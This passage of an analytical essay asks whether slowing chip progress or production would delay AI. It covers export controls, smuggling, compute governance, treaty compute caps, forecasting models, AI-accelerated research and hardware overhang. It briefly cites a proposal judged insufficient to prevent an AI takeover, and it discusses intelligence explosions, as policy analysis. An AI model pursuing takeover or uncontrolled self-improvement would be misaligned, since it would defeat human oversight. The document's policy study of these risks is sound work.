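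China's AI chips depend on the same scarce production lines. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that manufacturing capacity is a more immediate limit than design. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei's next Ascend AI processor should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. An earlier launch would not by itself give Huawei more capacity at SMIC's fabs.

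China needs its own lithography machines to escape this limit. It began producing advanced, domestically designed DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Reuters found that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It produces extreme ultraviolet light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. A Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the technology works, but experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap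 with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

The Shenzhen project supports Gwern's point about tacit knowledge, but it also shows that a country can get around the problem by hiring people who have that knowledge. Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers, whom China recruited with signing bonuses starting at $420,000. The same sources said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. The description of embargoes as "one-shot weapons" was therefore half right. The embargo pushed China into building replacements, as Gwern expected, but after four years it still works for the equipment that is hardest to replace.

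### Leaks and changes of policy

Finished chips are much easier to move than lithography machines. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Huawei also obtained AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary, until TSMC discovered the arrangement in 2024.

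Other routes have been legal or legally unclear. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800, a version of the A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the US government took a year to close that loophole. In May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* describes this as closing a potential loophole that the department had created a year earlier. Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) covers new limits on this remote access, announced on 16 November. The limits apply to exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens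 Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

The US government has also loosened its rules. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era plan to cap AI chip exports to most of the world. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, with officials reviewing each application. Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* adds that China may not use the chips for military purposes or import more than half as many as American customers buy. But Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to use the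 annual defence bill to ban sales of the next, faster generation to China for 18 months. The bill had not passed by 4 December.

These reversals make sense if the goal is to stay ahead of China while still selling chips, but they would make little sense if it were to slow AI. The policy is much closer to the self-interested cartel that "see" described than to the restraint Gwern imagined.

### Compute governance

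Other researchers study how governments could use chips to regulate AI itself. The main paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024), argues that compute, the computation used to build and run AI, is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a handful of companies control the supply chain.

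The last reason is Gwern's, but Sastry and colleagues want to use it differently. They discuss three aims:

- **Visibility** means knowing who has large amounts of compute and what they do with it, for example through a register of AI chips.
- **Allocation** means steering compute towards useful projects or towards people who would otherwise go without.
- **Enforcement** means stopping dangerous projects, perhaps through limits built into the chips.

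None of these requires chips to improve more slowly. The paper mentions changing the overall pace of AI as one possible use of allocation, but it also recommends leaving small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone. A slowdown of Moore's law would affect those too, including the chips in the cheapest phones.

The similarity is not evidence that Gwern influenced this work, because anyone looking for a weak point in the chip supply would find the same few companies, and Western governments had already restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) is better evidence that AI safety researchers read Gwern's essay early on. It cites the essay for the argument that a few expensive chip factories would be easy to regulate and hard to build in secret.

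Some governments have since set compute thresholds in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. Developers who exceed these thresholds have extra duties, such as assessing risks or publishing safety plans, but neither law limits how much compute they can use for training.

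### Proposals for an international limit

By early December 2026, no government had adopted a limit on chips or compute meant to slow AI everywhere rather than only in a rival country, though several groups had proposed one. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, wants a much lower cap. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for 2023's GPT-4. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and accept monitoring. Any cluster more powerful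 than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superhuman AI closer.

The draft relies on the United States and China leading the coalition together, which "see" thought impossible. Whether it is possible depends on how serious each government thinks the danger is. Suppose that by holding back, each country loses c in growth and military strength but removes half of a shared danger that would do each of them r in harm. A country gains from holding back alone only if r/2 is greater than c. If r is between c and 2c, both are better off with an agreement, but each does better still by cheating, so neither will sign without a way to check on the other. If r is less than c, no agreement is worth having.

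"See" in effect assumed that governments would put r close to zero, which was a fair description of 2012. The treaty's drafters think r is enormous, and much of their plan deals with verification, which relies on chips being countable and large data centres being hard to hide. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

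Critics object that such a system would reduce freedom. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in whoever kept access to the strongest models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly argue against treating AI like nuclear material. They think keeping AI in few hands would require extreme measures and leave society dependent on a few providers and less able to cope when something went wrong. Sastry and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that badly designed controls could harm privacy and centralise power, and propose safeguards such as regular reviews of which chips the rules cover.

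The objection is strongest against a low, fixed threshold. At around $30,000 a chip, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s works out to roughly $480,000, so it would affect companies and university laboratories but hardly any private individuals. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same computing power would cost $30,000 after a decade, and inspectors would have to watch far more people. A government that wanted to keep the threshold without that much surveillance would then have a reason to slow chip progress too.

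## Would scarcer or slower-improving chips delay AI?

In 2012 Gwern expected slower chips to hold back brain emulation more than AI built from scratch, which Gwern thought would depend mainly on mathematical insight. Instead, deep learning made AI depend heavily on computation. It trains large networks of simple computing units on huge amounts of data, and the results improve fairly predictably as the networks, the data and the computation grow. Later in 2012, a network trained on two gaming graphics cards won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training a leading model now takes on the order of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the low end of Gwern's range for brain emulation, that would take more than three years.

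A hardware slowdown would therefore now delay the route Gwern expected it to favour. It might even help emulation arrive first, since a lack of brain data currently limits emulation more than a lack of processing power does. Gwern concedes in a footnote to *Slowing Moore's Law* that real AI would probably blend the two routes, in which case slower chips would delay both.

By 2020 Gwern was a prominent advocate of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that training fairly simple networks at ever larger scale can produce general intelligence. In a 2022 comment, Gwern wrote that scaling was far from the majority of AI research, but was "the majority of research that will matter". If that is right, restricting chips would slow AI more than Gwern supposed in 2012, but it would no longer be a way to favor AI built from scratch over brain emulation.

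### Better chips, more chips and total compute

Gwern conflates three quantities that grow at very different speeds: price-performance (the amount of computation per dollar of hardware), the number of chips made each year, and the total compute in use.

The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows roughly 1.4-fold a year. Denser transistors, which are Moore's law in the strict sense, account for a factor of about 1.25. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown much faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an early 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. If each year's chips are also about 1.4 times as powerful as the last, the number of chips made must be growing about 2.4-fold a year.

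| Quantity | Rough growth per year | If chip research stopped | If chip production stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.4-fold | Levels off | Levels off, and used chips become dearer |
| AI chips made each year | 2.4-fold | Could keep growing | Falls to zero |
| AI compute in use | 3.3-fold | Grows about 2.4-fold | Stops growing, then shrinks as chips fail |

Most of the growth in AI compute comes from companies buying more chips rather than from chips getting better. If performance per dollar stopped improving but spending kept rising at the same pace, total compute would double about every ten months instead of every seven.

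Ending production would do far more. At 3.3-fold growth a year, about 70 percent of the compute in use is less than a year old, so after a year without new chips the world would have only 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. But the existing chips would keep running, so a company with enough of them to train a leading model in three months could train another every three months, and could use better methods each time.

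The quantities also affect one another. Chip sales pay for chip research, so a long halt in production would probably slow price-performance as well.

### What slower compute growth might do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by "time horizon", the time a human needs to do software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute used for AI also grew exponentially.

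Their model has two parts. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing too. Written as growth rates of logarithms:

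- growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)
- growth of algorithmic efficiency = k × growth of experimental compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and take k, about 0.95, from earlier work. Their figures imply that training compute grew almost fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold, so effective compute grew nearly 14-fold. Raising 14 to the power 0.45 gives about 3.3, so the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

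If training and experimental compute grow in step, both terms in the first equation are proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth then halves the growth rate of time horizon, so its doubling time rises from seven months to 14. A 16-fold rise, say from one-hour to 16-hour tasks, is four doublings and would take 56 months instead of 28.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the delay from Gwern's milder option, ending chip research. If that stretched the doubling time of compute from seven months to about ten, the 16-fold rise would take about 39 months, less than a year longer than before. This assumes that AI developers' own compute grows in line with the world total and that they don't spend more to make up the difference.

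The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The estimate of algorithmic progress is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold a year.

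The forecasts are based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for month-long tasks would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

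The starting trend is already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024, which would turn a seven-month doubling into a five-month one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. Faster progress means fewer months of delay, but if the model is right, halving compute growth would still double the waiting time.

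### Progress on fixed hardware

The model's biggest assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But in that version research labour grew only as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems that do research could make it grow much faster.

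Algorithms already account for a large share of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many tests on a common scale and separated the gains due to better software from those due to more training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Training compute itself grows four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms are responsible for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of perhaps 60 to 80 percent.

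Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On this evidence, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing could still make considerable progress for some time.

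AI may also be speeding up the search for better algorithms. A team from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI and not to extra compute.

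The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR adds in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also getting harder to make.

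A good reply to all this is that research itself uses a great deal of compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, while crediting algorithms with most of the recent gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half.

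Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. A chip shortage would therefore slow AI-driven research without stopping it, and how long the slowdown lasted would depend on how fast AI labour grew.

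Some algorithms also work much better at large scale, so their benefits partly depend on having more chips. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which this change was worth a sixfold increase in compute at about 10¹⁵ training operations and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives about 91-fold. If compute had stayed at the lowest of these levels, the Transformer would have looked like a fairly modest improvement.

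Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small over short periods. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and another the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. If its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, which is still a large gain. Davidson's numbers are invented, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

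For Davidson, the outcome depends on whether algorithmic efficiency grows faster than the research effort put into it. If so, each improvement in AI researchers brings the next one sooner, even on fixed hardware; otherwise, progress slows to a stop. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. On either view, a chip freeze of a year or two looks unlikely to stop algorithmic progress, but a freeze of a decade would keep researchers from reaching the larger scales at which something like the Transformer shows its full value.

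Governments could also restrict research compute directly, without limiting chip production. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15 percent of their compute to improve capabilities, with independent auditors checking. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

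### Losing Taiwan's fabs

The most extreme plausible shock to chip production is a war over Taiwan. In October 2022 Gwern wrote that an invasion attempt would effectively destroy TSMC and set AI scaling back "by years, possibly decades". Gwern's reasons included the cost of fabs, the loss of know-how and warier investors.

A commenter objected that Samsung had acquired much of TSMC's know-how, so American AI would not fall far behind. But Samsung's and Intel's fabs also rely on materials and parts from Taiwan. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the US Semiconductor Industry Association, thought in 2022 that the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind without Taiwan's engineers. Another 2022 forecast was that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

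More recent estimates mostly concern the economic damage. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. TSMC's first fab in Arizona offers some guidance on how long AI might be delayed. The company announced the fab in May 2020 and took nearly five years to reach volume production, even with its headquarters intact and experienced engineers available to help. The plant produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

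How long the setback lasted would depend mainly on how fast the surviving plants could expand. TSMC makes around 90 percent of leading-edge processors, so suppose the other companies could supply only a tenth of the AI chips planned for the next year. At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute would otherwise have more than tripled in that year. Reaching the same level would take ten years if the surviving plants never expanded, or about three and a half if they doubled their output every year. "Years" therefore seems right. For the setback to last "decades", the rest of the industry would have to replace almost none of the lost capacity. Existing data centres would keep working unless the war damaged them too.

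### Is it too late for chip policy?

In a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post about the contest between the United States and China, the author argued that a policy that takes ten years to work is useless if AI that can transform the world is only a few years away. Decisions about fabs would matter over the next decade but not before 2028, so in a fast takeoff the location of the chips was already settled. If AI developed slowly, the author argued, chips would go wherever they earned the most, and the countries that used AI well would benefit no matter who made the hardware.

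Erich Grunewald, whose work on chip smuggling appears above, replied that the author had confused controls on finished chips with controls on chipmaking equipment. He said chip controls introduced in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, while equipment controls would take until about 2030. Another reply was that timelines are not simply short or long, and that a large lead in compute lets a country run far more AI systems even if its models are no better.

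In an addendum to the post, the author accepted that export controls on chips probably do matter, but maintained that policies on where to produce them don't. The author also came to agree that renting computing is a poorer substitute for owning chips than the post had assumed. The author did not change position on equipment restrictions, because restrictions that begin to work around 2030 would do little for people who expect the decisive developments by then.

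The objection is strongest against slowing Moore's law itself. By 2025, Nvidia had publicly announced plans for a generation of chips due in late 2028, and the manufacturing processes behind them were well advanced. Stopping research at the end of 2026 would barely change the chips on sale before about 2029, but stopping deliveries of finished chips would have an effect within months. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. On that timescale, only limits on using existing chips would have much effect.

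### Hardware overhang

A restriction might also make later progress more sudden by creating a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that better methods or the end of the restriction could quickly put to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea of an overhang in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) to argue for developing advanced AI sooner. He thought the transition would probably be slower and easier to manage with less spare compute.

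The objection is a reasonable one against limits on training. If governments capped the size of training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips at the current pace, the world would have about 11 times as much AI compute when the cap ended as when it began. Developers could then scale up training by several steps at once. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, but they would still want chips to serve customers.

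The hardware overhang objection is much weaker against limits on production, because there would be no growing stockpile of chips to release. Once the limits ended, fabs would need time to make new chips. Gwern's proposal therefore largely avoids a hardware overhang, though unused algorithmic ideas could still pile up if researchers lacked the compute to try them at scale.

Better algorithms also make the chips people already have more dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) took Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations as very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the most capable Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the important figure is the compute needed for the dangerous abilities. Nesov guessed that recent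 improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third, but that a model like Claude Fable 5 would still need around 10²⁶ operations.

If training requirements kept falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over two and a half years. That would put it under the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which helps explain why the treaty would also ban research into more efficient algorithms. Slower chip progress would help little. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms sixfold, the cost of training a model of given ability falls more than eightfold a year, and freezing the price of computing would only reduce that to sixfold.
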